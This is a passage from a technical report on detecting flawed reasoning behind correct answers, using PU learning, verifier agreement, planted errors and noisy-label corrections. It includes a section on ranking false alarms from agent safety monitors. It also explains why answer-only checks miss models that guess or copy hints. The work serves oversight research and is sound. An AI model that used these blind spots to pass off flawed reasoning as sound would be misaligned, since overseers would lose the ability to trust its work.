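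Under SCAR, recall is the share of labeled flaws that the classifier flags, but precision again requires the class prior. Bekker and Davis describe a common metric for tuning without the class prior, which is recall squared divided by the share of all outputs flagged. This is proportional to precision times recall, so it is high only when both are reasonably high.

### Published results that used true labels

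Many PU methods have adjustable settings, such as the learning rate or when to stop training. Wang, Wu and colleagues found that researchers often chose these settings using a validation set with true labels for both classes. A developer who needs PU learning does not have such a set; if they did, they could use it to train an ordinary classifier. The published scores therefore come from settings that the methods' intended users could not have identified.

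The effect varies greatly between methods. On the first grouping of the CIFAR-10 photographs, the Holistic-PU method had an accuracy of 81.8% when the researchers chose its settings with true labels, but 50.2%, about the same as guessing, when they used proxy accuracy. Most methods lost much less. For example, VPU fell from 85.8% to 84.9% and uPU from 82.0% to 80.2%.

The choice of proxy also matters. When the researchers used proxy AUROC to choose settings for P³MIX-E, its true AUROC on those photographs was 0.93 but its accuracy was 50.0%. It ranked the images well but its threshold was useless, because proxy AUROC does not depend on the threshold. A developer could choose a classifier by proxy AUROC and then use an audited sample to set the threshold.

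### Estimating errors from agreement

If several verifiers judge the same outputs, how often they agree can be used to estimate how accurate each one is. *FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2015 method of this kind. That method assumes that, among outputs with the same true label, verifiers make mistakes independently of each other. Any two verifiers then agree more often than chance only because the judgments of both are correlated with the true label.

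Suppose half of the outputs are flawed and each verifier answers +1 or −1. Let a verifier's edge be twice its balanced accuracy minus 1, where balanced accuracy is the average of its success rates on the two classes. Under independence, the covariance of two verifiers' answers is the product of their edges. Three verifiers with balanced accuracies of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70 have edges of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, so their covariances are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The developer observes only the covariances, but can recover the first verifier's edge from them:

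√(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8.

The square root could also be negative, so the method assumes that most of the verifiers are better than chance. If the classes are unequal in size, the method can estimate the imbalance from the joint covariances of three verifiers at a time, and then estimate each verifier's success rate on each class.

This calculation gives wrong accuracies when verifiers share mistakes. If the errors of the first two verifiers have a correlation of 0.25, the covariance of their outputs rises from 0.48 to 0.60. The estimated accuracies become 0.95, 0.84 and 0.68, which are too high for the first two verifiers and too low for the independent one.

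Lee and colleagues do not expect independence to hold for language models. On their data, the 2015 method chose correct responses less often than a plain average of the verifiers' scores in 7 of 10 settings. FUSE therefore includes a check that needs no labels. Under independence, certain ratios between the three-way and two-way covariances must be equal, so FUSE picks the cutoff for each verifier's scores that brings these ratios closest to equal. It then estimates the error rates and uses them to weight the verifiers.

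This works fairly well for choosing among responses. On questions from GPQA Diamond answered by Llama 3.3 70B, FUSE chose a correct response 64.4% of the time, compared with 57.6% for plain averaging and 64.1% for a method that had true labels for 5% of the questions. On 649 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, FUSE did only slightly better than picking at random (54.3% against 52.1%). These tests measure whether the final answer is correct, so they do not show that FUSE can estimate how often correct answers rest on flawed reasoning.

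For that task, the verifiers' most likely shared mistake is to judge a solution only by its answer. Suppose three verifiers judge 1,000 solutions, and each approves the 600 with correct answers and rejects the other 400. Because they always agree, the method estimates that 40% of the solutions are flawed and that all three verifiers are perfect. In fact 55% are flawed, because 150 of the solutions with correct answers have bad reasoning, and the verifiers miss all of them. The independence check would not catch this, because the verifiers behave exactly like perfect judges of whether the answer is correct.

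Shared errors are common. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked ten open-weight judges which of two responses was better. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21, so the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Stronger models had more correlated errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Mixing strong and weak judges increased the independent evidence. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

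Repeated answers from one model have the same weakness. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) found that agreement among five answers to a database question separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.749. But they also describe a query that counts only 2 sites in a state with 213 because staff had stopped filling in the location column years earlier. A model could make that mistake in all five answers.

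Medical researchers face a similar problem when they evaluate diagnostic tests without a definitive test for comparison. A simulation study, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, found that wrongly assuming independence biases the estimates, but is still much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth. Modeling the dependence only partly solves this because it adds unknowns. Three yes-or-no tests produce eight patterns of results, which provide seven independent frequencies. The model that assumes independence already has seven unknowns: two error rates for each test and the prevalence. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, note that with further terms for dependence, the data no longer determine a unique answer. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared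 errors on a small trusted set, which requires some true labels.

### Planting known errors

A developer can also create true labels by inserting an error into the reasoning of a solution with a correct answer, then checking whether the classifier detects it. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, did this with 720 mathematics solutions. Three language models judged each solution in its original form and in four edited versions. The table shows how often the models accepted the reasoning.

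| Version | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | about 85% | about 92% | about 87% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Same wrong answer used throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number in the middle had no measurable effect on any judge. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 mostly rejected solutions whose final answer did not match the reasoning, and they were more lenient when the wrong answer appeared consistently. Taşaltı and colleagues point out that two judges that both follow the final answer will agree for the wrong reason. The planted errors revealed this problem, whereas comparing the judges' verdicts with each other would have made the judges look reliable.

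Conceptual errors can be just as hard to catch. In a test from *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, researchers took 60 clean responses and misstated a rule, criterion or formula in each without changing any digits. Four judges each labeled at most about a third of these defects as errors.

A planted edit is not always a real flaw. Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether each changed number affected later steps, so some edits may amount to forgivable typos. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), judges accepted 78% to 99% of solutions with a required step deleted. But the judges were asked whether the answer followed, and accepting a solution is defensible if the reader can easily fill in the missing step.

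Planted errors may also differ from the ones models make. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that 32.9% of a model's failed solutions contained a false equation that the researchers could locate. In the others, every equation was true, but the model had often misread the question or followed the wrong plan. One solution multiplied 16 eggs by the 3 eaten at breakfast, then calculated correctly from there. The detector flagged 12% of the solutions that correctly carried out a wrong plan, compared with 18.3% of correct solutions, a weakness that a test using only planted arithmetic errors would not reveal.

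*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) found a similar gap in training. Models that had learned to correct planted errors in multiplication did far worse on their own errors, by more than 40 percentage points for Gemma and Llama.

This limits how far a developer can use planted errors to correct an estimate of contamination. Suppose reviewers examine all 600 correct outputs, plus 50 extra solutions that contain planted errors. They catch 40 of the 50 and find 120 natural flaws, without rejecting any sound work. Dividing 120 by their 80% success rate gives an estimate of 150 flawed outputs. But if they catch only 60% of natural flaws, the true number is 200, and the developer could not detect the difference from the results on the planted errors.

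## Why wrong answers misrepresent the flaws behind correct ones

An outcome check labels a flaw only when it makes the final answer wrong. The labeled flaws are therefore mostly of kinds that lead to wrong answers, unlike most of the flaws hidden behind correct ones. This violates the selected-completely-at-random (SCAR) assumption that every flaw is equally likely to be labeled.

Researchers who read traces find different flaws behind wrong and correct answers. In the wrong-answer traces that *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) examined, early errors typically carried through to the end. Behind correct answers, Ding and colleagues point to guessing and jumps in reasoning. More than half of the flaws that Mang and colleagues counted behind correct answers were gaps in justification, such as never checking that x is nonzero. Skipping that check doesn't affect the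 answer if x is nonzero, whereas an early arithmetic error usually changes everything after it.

### Slips and shortcuts

Suppose the 550 flawed solutions in the running example consist of 380 slips, such as sign errors and bad arithmetic, and 170 shortcuts, such as guessing or generalizing from a few cases.

| Kind of flaw | Wrong answer (labeled) | Correct answer (hidden) | Total | Share labeled |
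|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | 360 | 20 | 380 | 0.95 |
| Shortcuts | 40 | 130 | 170 | 0.24 |
| All flaws | 400 | 150 | 550 | 0.73 |

Shortcuts make up 10% of the labeled flaws but 87% of the hidden ones. The developer sees only the 400 wrong answers and 600 correct ones, the same counts as before, so they can't detect the problem from the totals.

The mismatch can make the density-ratio estimate of contamination far too low. To get this estimate, the developer divides each kind of trace's share of the unlabeled data by its share of the labeled data and takes the lowest ratio. In the ideal case for this method, sound traces never look like slips or shortcuts. Even then, the ratio is 21.7% / 10% ≈ 2.17 for shortcuts and 3.3% / 90% ≈ 0.04 for slips, so the developer would estimate a contamination rate of about 4% when the true rate is 25%.

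The classifier would fail even if the true rate were known. A naive classifier that recognizes both kinds of flaw gives shortcuts a score of 40/170 ≈ 0.24. With a label frequency of 0.73, the SCAR correction turns this score into a 12% chance of a flaw when the answer is correct, but the true chance is 100%. At the score cutoff of 0.57, the classifier flags the 20 hidden slips and misses all 130 hidden shortcuts.

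The ranking is still right in this example because sound solutions score zero, but a small change can make it wrong. Suppose that 60 of the 450 sound solutions contain a slip that the model later corrects, and that the classifier can't distinguish these from uncorrected slips. All the traces with slips then score 360/440 ≈ 0.82, far above the traces with shortcuts. A reviewer who reads the 80 highest-scoring correct outputs will find 20 flawed ones, or 25%, which is no better than reading 80 at random.

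Kumar and Lambert (2023), in *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)*, propose correcting the estimate of contamination by sorting the labeled positives into clusters, comparing each cluster separately with the whole unlabeled set, and adding up the results. In the example, the estimates are 20/600 = 3.3% for the slips and 130/600 = 21.7% for the shortcuts, which add up to the correct 25%.

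This works only if the clusters match real differences between flaws. If the method split the slips into two groups that look alike, it would count the same 20 hidden slips in both groups, and the total would rise to 28.3%. Kumar and Lambert also warn that the estimate may be too low if some hidden positives have no labeled counterpart. A model that copies a correct hint always gets the right answer, so this kind of flaw might never appear among the wrong answers.

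### Reweighting by the chance of a label

Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, proposed a weaker assumption than SCAR. Under selected at random (SAR), some flaws can be more likely to carry a label than others, as long as the chance depends only on observed features. This chance is the propensity score:

e(x) = Pr(s = 1 | x, y = 1).

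In the example, it is 0.95 for slips and 0.24 for shortcuts. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, use it to correct the training risk. Let mᵢ be the loss for failing to flag output i, and aᵢ the loss for flagging it. The reweighted risk over n outputs is

R = (1/n) × [Σ over labeled outputs (mᵢ/eᵢ + (1 − 1/eᵢ)aᵢ) + Σ over unlabeled outputs aᵢ].

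To see why this works, consider a flawed output with propensity e. It carries a label with probability e and otherwise counts as sound, so its expected contribution is

e × [m/e + (1 − 1/e)a] + (1 − e)a = m,

which is the correct loss for a flawed output. A sound output never carries a label, so it contributes a, which is also correct.

Each labeled flaw thus stands for 1/e flaws in total. The table compares this with SCAR, which gives every labeled flaw the same weight.

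| Kind of flaw | Labeled | Total implied by SCAR (weight 1.375) | Total implied by separate propensities | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | 360 | 495 | 380 (weight 1.06) | 380 |
| Shortcuts | 40 | 55 | 170 (weight 4.25) | 170 |

SCAR gets the overall total of 550 right but fills it with slips.

However, the developer has to know the propensities, which is possible in a few cases. For example, a blind guess on a four-option question is wrong 75% of the time, so 300 wrong guesses imply about 100 correct ones. For most flaws, nobody knows how often they lead to a wrong answer.

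Low propensities also increase the data needed for learning. *Risk bounds for PU learning under Selected At Random assumption* (2022) assumes that every propensity exceeds some minimum above zero. *Beyond Myopia* (2023) writes out the resulting limit on the classifier's extra error, in which the number of examples is multiplied by this minimum. With a minimum of 0.24 instead of 0.73, the developer needs roughly three times as much data for the same guarantee.

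### Estimating unknown propensities

A naive score of 0.24 could mean that all such traces are flawed and 24% of them are labeled, or that only 24% are flawed and all of those are labeled. Gerych, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recovering the Propensity Score from Biased Positive Unlabeled Data* that infinitely many such combinations fit the data equally well. In one of them, every unlabeled example is negative, which here would mean that all 600 correct outputs are sound.

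Bekker and colleagues therefore require the propensity to depend on fewer features than the classifier uses. Their algorithm, SAR-EM, alternates between estimating which unlabeled examples are positive and refitting both the classifier and a model of the propensities. For reasoning traces, the propensity could reasonably depend on the format of the question, since guesses succeed more often on multiple-choice questions. But it also depends on the kind of flaw, which the classifier needs its other features to recognize.

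Gerych and colleagues show that the propensities are recoverable if an example's features always determine whether it is positive. Any kind of trace that is ever labeled must then be flawed, and its naive score equals its propensity. This solves the slips-and-shortcuts example, but it fails when sound traces with corrected slips look like flawed ones. In their tests on photographs and restaurant reviews, the estimated propensities were off by an average of 0.13 and 0.15, compared with 0.20 and 0.21 for SAR-EM. However, the researchers assigned the propensities themselves and kept them between 0.1 and 0.9, so the tests included no positives that are almost never labeled.

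Another option is to assume that less obvious flaws are less likely to be labeled, which Bekker and Davis call the probabilistic gap assumption. If η is the probability that a trace is flawed given its features, the gap is η − (1 − η), and the propensity e, the probability that a flawed trace is labeled, must rise with it. The naive classifier's score is e × η. Under this assumption both factors rise together, so the classifier still ranks traces correctly even though its probabilities are wrong.

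Whether a flaw spoils the answer depends on its consequences, not on how obvious it is. Sometimes the two match, since a trace full of contradictions usually ends in a wrong answer and a trace that omits one check often ends in a correct one. But crossing out the sixes in 16/64 is a glaring error that gives the correct answer, 1/4, while a dropped minus sign is easy to overlook and usually makes the answer wrong. Suppose a blatant shortcut has η (the probability that the reasoning is flawed) of 0.95 and a propensity (the probability that flawed reasoning leads to a wrong answer) of 0.2, while a possible sign error has η = 0.5 and a propensity of 0.9. Their naive scores, the products of these numbers, are 0.19 and 0.45, so the classifier ranks the blatant flaw lower.

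Gerych and colleagues also consider a stricter version, in which the propensity is proportional to η. The probability of a flaw is then the square root of the ratio of the naive score to the highest score in the data. For the shortcuts in the example, this gives √(0.235 / 0.947) ≈ 0.50. This is closer than the 0.32 that SCAR gives before anyone checks the answer, but it is still too low, because every one of these traces is flawed.

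### When the classifier can check the answer

All these methods fail if the classifier's input reveals whether the answer is right. The propensity e is then 1 for flawed solutions with wrong answers and 0 for those with correct answers. SAR still holds, because the chance of a label depends only on the input. But the weight 1/e is undefined when e is 0, and there are no labeled flawed solutions with correct answers to reweight.

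The labels would be the same whether none or all of the 600 correct outputs were flawed, so no algorithm can tell these cases apart from the labels alone. A classifier might still recognize a hidden flaw because it resembles one behind a wrong answer, but this depends on how the network generalizes, and reweighting doesn't ensure it.

This problem arises even if the classifier is an imperfect solver. Suppose it judges whether an answer is right with 95% accuracy. It would judge about 126 of the 170 shortcuts to have correct answers, and only 2 of those would actually have wrong answers and be labeled. The propensity in this group is about 0.016, so each labeled shortcut would have to represent about 63 solutions. One more or one fewer labeled example would greatly change the estimated number of shortcuts.

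A more capable model makes the problem worse. It may be better at judging reasoning, but it is also better at answering the questions, and knowing the right answers is enough to predict the labels.

### Partial remedies

The developer could hide the answer from the classifier by deleting the second half of the trace. Deleting only the last line is rarely enough, because the step before it usually contains the result. If early errors carry through to the end, as they typically did in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, the first half will often still contain the error.

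Masking the later part of a solution also removes any flaw that occurs there, such as a miracle step that jumps to the correct answer. A strong classifier could also finish the half-written solution itself and work out whether it was heading for the right answer. Even if masking worked perfectly, it would only raise the propensity of shortcuts from 0 back to 0.24, and 90% of the labeled flaws would still be slips.

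The developer could also compare only solutions to the same problem, so that the classifier can't use difficulty as a substitute for reasoning. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 solutions are for easy problems, with 50 wrong answers, and the other 500 are for hard problems, with 350 wrong answers. A classifier that used only the problem would separate wrong from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.81. If wrong answers are compared only with correct answers to the same problem, its AUROC drops to 0.50.

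But the final answer becomes an even stronger clue, because all correct solutions to a problem share it. The developer would have to hide the answer too, and hidden shortcuts would still be unlabeled examples that look unlike most of the labeled flaws.

A more promising approach is to give the classifier only features that are equally common in labeled and hidden flaws. Suppose 60% of slips and 60% of shortcuts contain a step that doesn't follow from the previous one, and sound traces never do. Such a step appears in 90 of the 600 correct outputs, or 15%, so the density ratio is 15% / 60% = 0.25, which is the true contamination rate. If 5% of sound traces also contain one, the estimate rises to 31%, which is still much closer to the true rate than 4%.

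However, a classifier limited to this feature misses the other 40% of flaws, and adding a feature that distinguishes slips from shortcuts would bring the bias back. The developer also can't confirm that a feature is as common in hidden flaws as in those behind wrong answers without reading some correct outputs.

Finally, the developer could look for wrong answers with better reasoning. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trained a model to write coherent solutions that end in wrong answers. Most of the errors were subtle mistakes of knowledge rather than obvious failures of logic. Such examples might help a classifier detect subtler errors, although the study used them to improve problem solving, not to detect flaws. But they contain only errors that led to wrong answers, so they are a poor substitute for examples of correct answers reached by lucky guesses or copied hints.

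### Relying on sound solutions instead

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2020), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift*, allow the labeled positives to be completely different from the ones the classifier must find. In return, the negatives, which here are the sound solutions, must come from a single fixed distribution. The method needs two unlabeled collections: a source set, whose hidden flaws resemble the labeled ones, and a target set, where the flaws may be of any kind. It also needs the flawed share of each set. The two-step version works as follows:

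1. Train a PU classifier on the labeled flaws and the source set, and estimate the probability that each source output is sound.
2. Weight each source output by this probability. The weighted collection serves as a sample of sound solutions.
3. Use this sample and the target set to train the final classifier.

The last step reverses the usual PU calculation. If π is the flawed share of the target set, then

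πM = N − (1 − π)S,

where M is the average loss for failing to flag flawed outputs, N is the average loss for leaving target outputs unflagged, and S is the same loss for sound outputs. The developer estimates S from the weighted sample and never needs a labeled flaw of the kind that appears in the target set.

The table shows error rates for the two-step method (the better of its two variants), the non-negative estimator (nnPU), and ordinary training with true labels.

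| Test | Labeled positives | Positives to find | Two-step | nnPU | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, no shift | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 10.0% | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Handwritten digits, partial shift | 7, 9 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 7.1% | 35.1% | 2.8% |
| Handwritten digits, complete shift | 1, 3 | 5, 7 | 3.1% | 30.9% | 1.1% |
| Email | Spam from 2005 | Spam from 2007 | 25.1% | 40.9% | 0.6% |

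The two-step method did worse than nnPU without a shift but far better with one. The email test is harder because the legitimate messages changed too. Most older ones came from the energy company Enron, and most newer ones came from a university server. The method still beat nnPU, but its error rate was about 40 times that of ordinary training.

For reasoning, the target set would be the 600 correct outputs. A suitable source set is harder to find. The original batch of 1,000 solutions is unsuitable because 31% of its flaws are shortcuts, compared with 10% of the labeled flaws. The first step would give each shortcut a 68% chance of being sound, and shortcuts would make up about a fifth of the supposedly sound sample.

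A better source might be correct answers to questions that are hard to get right by luck. For example, a developer could ask the same science questions with and without answer options. Correct answers to the open version should include fewer lucky guesses, and using them would also avoid the zero-propensity problem, because both sets would contain only correct answers. But this works only if sound reasoning looks the same in both versions. A model that properly rules out three of four options writes a different kind of solution from one that derives the answer directly, and the classifier could mistake that difference for a flaw.

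### The nearest tested case

The closest published test of this selection problem concerns false alarms from safety monitors. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies monitors that read records of an agent's actions and flag unsafe behavior. Many alarms are false, and the goal is to rank the likely false ones first for reviewers.

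Their positive class is safe behavior, the reverse of the convention for flawed reasoning, but the structure is the same.

| | Flawed reasoning | Safety alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Positive class | Flawed solutions | Safe records |
| Labeled positives | Flawed solutions with wrong answers | Verified safe records that raised no alarm |
| Hidden positives | Flawed solutions with correct answers | Safe records that raised an alarm |
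| What separates them | The outcome check | The monitor |

In both cases, the check separates every labeled positive from every hidden positive. Yan and colleagues tested four combinations of benchmark and monitor, with 40 verified safe records in each. They had true labels for 510 alarms and used those labels only for evaluation. Of these alarms, 239 were false.

The method first trains a classifier to distinguish verified safe records from alarms, which approximates the monitor's decision. It then shifts the safe records toward the classifier's decision boundary so they resemble false alarms, and reduces the penalty for ranking a plausible false alarm as safe. Three separately trained models rank the alarms, and a single model learns from their combined ranking. Finally, the method adjusts the order based on how the alarms relate to each other and to the safe records.

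The main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which averages precision over all levels of recall. A random ordering would score about 0.49 here, the average share of false alarms. The table gives averages over the four combinations, along with the number of false alarms a reviewer would find near the top of the list.

| Method | AUPRC | AUROC | False alarms in top 27 | False alarms in top 104 |
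|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order (expected) | 0.49 | 0.50 | 12.6 | 48.9 |
| nnPU | 0.534 | 0.552 | 12.7 | 52.3 |
| SAR-EM | 0.541 | 0.545 | 12.0 | 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, judging each record directly | 0.578 | 0.572 | 18.0 | 50.0 |
| PULDA, the best existing PU method | 0.592 | 0.594 | 17.0 | 53.3 |
| Yan and colleagues' method | 0.644 | 0.617 | 22.7 | 65.0 |

The new method's AUPRC of 0.6444 was 5.27 to 16.98 percentage points higher than those of eight existing PU methods. nnPU found no more false alarms in its top 27 than a random order would. SAR-EM did no better, even though it explicitly models the selection. This result is expected from the zero-propensity argument, because no labeled safe record had raised an alarm.

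The improvement is useful but modest. An AUROC of 0.617 means the method still ranks a genuine alarm above a false one in about 38% of comparisons. The step meant to correct the selection raised AUPRC only from 0.584 to 0.604, and the rest of the gain came from combining models and adjusting the order. On a larger set of 4,054 alarms, of which 638 were false, the method reached an AUPRC of 0.287, compared with 0.244 for PULDA.

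Yan and colleagues also report a ratio much like the one used to estimate contamination. It divides the share of alarms that look most like verified safe records by the share of verified safe records that look that way. During training, they use it to decide how many alarms to protect from the penalty and to set a target for the alarms' average predicted safety. They do not present it as an estimate of how many alarms are false, but their figures show what would happen if someone used it that way.

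| Benchmark and monitor | Ratio | Actual share of false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| ATBench, AgentDoG 1.5 | 2.4% | 53.6% |
| ATBench, Granite Guardian | 2.4% | 57.9% |
| TraceSafe, AgentDoG | 1.0% | 45.4% |
| TraceSafe, StepGuard | 1.3% | 39.4% |

The ratios come from separate training alarms, so the comparison is not exact, but the gap between them is larger than the gap between 4% and 25% in the slips-and-shortcuts example.

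Correct answers with flawed reasoning may be harder to find than false alarms. A cautious monitor probably flags some safe records that are only slightly more suspicious than the ones it passes, so shifting the safe records toward the boundary makes sense. But a lucky guess is a different kind of error from an arithmetic slip, so a similar shift applied to wrong answers may not represent it.

No published study appears to have trained a PU classifier on reasoning traces using wrong answers as the labeled class. In related work, *HaloScope* (2024) treats unlabeled model outputs as a mixture of true and false statements, *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) applies the PU risk to users' preferences, and *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) analyzes verifiers that learn only from correct proofs. A direct test would be to train the classifier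 on wrong and correct answers, then measure its AUROC only on correct answers whose reasoning people had checked.

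## Treating correct answers as noisy labels

PU learning assumes that all the labeled flaws are real, which in the running example means that all 400 wrong answers come from flawed reasoning. Noisy-label learning drops that assumption. It treats "correct answer" as an unreliable label for sound reasoning and "wrong answer" as an unreliable label for flawed reasoning.

Sound reasoning can end in an answer marked wrong because the reference answer is wrong or because the checker doesn't recognize the format. A model might also derive x = 8 correctly and then write x = 6 on the last line. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had two language models re-examine 226,000 solutions that a rule-based checker had rejected. Both models judged the answer correct in 38.5% of cases, and a manual review of 200 of these confirmed 199. The most common cause of these mistaken rejections was ordinary language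 in one of the answers, followed by differences in formatting and notation. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) re-examined a published set of supposedly wrong mathematics answers, judged 16.4% of them correct, and removed those. Some problems had several valid answers, but the reference listed only one.

The better the model, the larger the share of rejected answers that are right. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), one rule-based checker recognized 95% of right answers on one mathematics data set and 86% on another. Suppose a checker rejects 10% of right answers and all wrong ones. If a model answers 600 of 1,000 problems correctly, the checker rejects 60 right answers and 400 wrong ones, so 13% of the rejected answers are right. If the model answers 900 correctly, the figure is 90 out of 190, or 47%. Rejected answers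 from stronger models are therefore less reliable examples of flawed reasoning, although some of the rejected right answers will also rest on flawed reasoning.

### Two noise rates

Suppose that 20 of the 400 wrong answers in the running example come from sound reasoning.

| Reasoning | Wrong answer | Correct answer | Total | Share with the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 380 | 150 | 530 | 28.3% |
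| Sound | 20 | 450 | 470 | 4.3% |

The last column gives the noise rates, ρ₁ = 0.283 for flawed solutions and ρ₀ = 0.043 for sound ones. These differ from the contamination rates, which are 5% (20/400) for the wrong answers and 25% (150/600) for the correct ones.

Noise is class-conditional if the chance of a wrong label depends only on whether the solution is flawed or sound. PU learning under SCAR is the special case in which ρ₀ = 0 and ρ₁ = 1 − c, where c is the label frequency.

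### A corrected loss

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to correct the training loss when the noise is class-conditional. As before, let m be the loss for failing to flag an output and a the loss for flagging it. The classifier should incur m on flawed outputs and a on sound ones, but the developer sees only whether the answer is right. The method therefore looks for a loss L₁ for wrong answers and a loss L₀ for correct ones that give the right result on average:

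(1 − ρ₁)L₁ + ρ₁L₀ = m for a flawed output,

ρ₀L₁ + (1 − ρ₀)L₀ = a for a sound output.

Solving the two equations gives

L₁ = [(1 − ρ₀)m − ρ₁a] / J and L₀ = [(1 − ρ₁)a − ρ₀m] / J, where J = 1 − ρ₁ − ρ₀.

In the example, J = 0.674, so a wrong answer gets a loss of 1.42m − 0.42a and a correct answer gets 1.06a − 0.06m. Over all 1,000 solutions, the weights on m add up to 400 × 1.42 − 600 × 0.063 ≈ 530, the true number of flawed solutions, and the weights on a add up to 470, the number of sound ones.

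If ρ₀ = 0, the formulas reduce to the PU weights from earlier: 1.375m − 0.375a for a wrong answer and a for a correct one. Allowing for 20 sound solutions therefore changes the weights only slightly. The weights change much more when the wrong answers contain many sound solutions, as the table shows. The third row assumes that 38.5% of the 400 are sound, matching the share of right answers that Xu, Li and colleagues found among rejected solutions.

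| Sound solutions among the 400 | ρ₁ | ρ₀ | Loss for a wrong answer | Loss for a correct answer | Variance for a flawed output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0 | 1.38m − 0.38a | a | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 1.42m − 0.42a | 1.06a − 0.06m | 0.45 |
| 154 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 2.03m − 1.03a | 1.70a − 0.70m | 1.75 |
| 280 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 10.13m − 9.13a | 7.30a − 6.30m | 66.6 |

The last column is in units of (m − a)². The difference between L₁ and L₀ is (m − a) / J, so a label that flips with probability ρ₁ adds a variance of

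ρ₁(1 − ρ₁)(m − a)² / J².

As the sum of the noise rates approaches one, J approaches zero and the variance grows without limit. With 280 sound solutions among the wrong answers, the developer would need about 150 times as much data as with 20 to average out the label noise on flawed outputs equally well. With 300, a quarter of each set would be flawed, so the label would provide no information about the reasoning.

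Natarajan and colleagues tested the method by flipping labels at random. On the Heart data set, accuracy was 84.4% when they flipped 30% of the positive labels and 10% of the negative ones. When they flipped 40% of both, accuracy fell to 57.0%, barely better than the 55.6% from always predicting the larger class.

The corrected loss can also become negative, so a large network can overfit as with the unbiased PU estimator. *Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels* (2021) notes that the correction may make a convex loss non-convex. According to Natarajan and colleagues, the logistic loss stays convex but the hinge loss does not.

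A simpler option is to train an ordinary classifier and move its threshold. The threshold should be (1 − ρ₁ + ρ₀) / 2 to flag every unchecked output that is more likely flawed than sound. In the example this is 0.38, compared with 0.36 from the PU calculation.

Both options need the noise rates, which *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) describes as the main practical obstacle. Natarajan and colleagues chose the rates by cross-validation on the noisy data. Developers can avoid needing the rates by minimizing balanced error, the average of the error rates on the two classes. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, cite a proof that the classifier with the lowest balanced error on the noisy labels also has the lowest on the true ones, whatever the noise rates. This gives the developer a good classifier by that measure, but not an estimate of how many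 correct answers have flawed reasoning.

### Learning from two contaminated sets

Blanchard and colleagues studied when label noise can be determined from the data alone. One application was telling neutrons from gamma rays in a radiation detector. Neutron sources also emit gamma rays, and stray neutrons get into the gamma-ray recordings, so neither set of training examples is pure.

They model each set as a mixture. Let α be the flawed share of the correct answers and β the sound share of the wrong answers. If F and S are the distributions of flawed and sound traces, then

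correct answers = (1 − α)S + αF,

wrong answers = (1 − β)F + βS.

The data determine α, β, F and S under two conditions:

- **Limited noise.** α + β must be less than 1. Otherwise, the developer could swap the names "flawed" and "sound" and explain the data equally well. The example meets this condition, since 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30.
- **Mutual irreducibility.** The irreducibility condition from earlier must hold in both directions, so neither distribution may be a mixture containing the other.

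PU learning assumes that every wrong answer comes from flawed reasoning, so it needs only some kind of flawed trace that sound reasoning never produces. The wider noisy-label model, which drops this assumption, also needs some kind of sound trace that flawed reasoning never produces.

Suppose that 40% of flawed traces contradict themselves but sound ones never do, and that 60% of sound traces include a full independent check but flawed ones never do. Contradictions then appear in 38% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones, a ratio of r = 10/38 ≈ 0.263. Full checks appear in 3% of wrong answers and 45% of correct ones, a ratio of q = 3/45 ≈ 0.067. The formulas

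α = r(1 − q) / (1 − rq) and β = q(1 − r) / (1 − rq)

recover the true values of 25% and 5%.

If 10% of flawed traces also include what looks like a full check, q rises to 0.263 and both estimates become 20.8%. An error about one set therefore also distorts the estimate for the other. The developer would get no warning, because any two different sets have exactly one solution that meets both conditions. Blanchard and colleagues show that this solution attributes as much of the data as possible to noise.

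Mutual irreducibility fails if solutions in which the model copies a hint and then writes a perfect derivation can resemble every kind of sound trace.

### Noise that depends on the input

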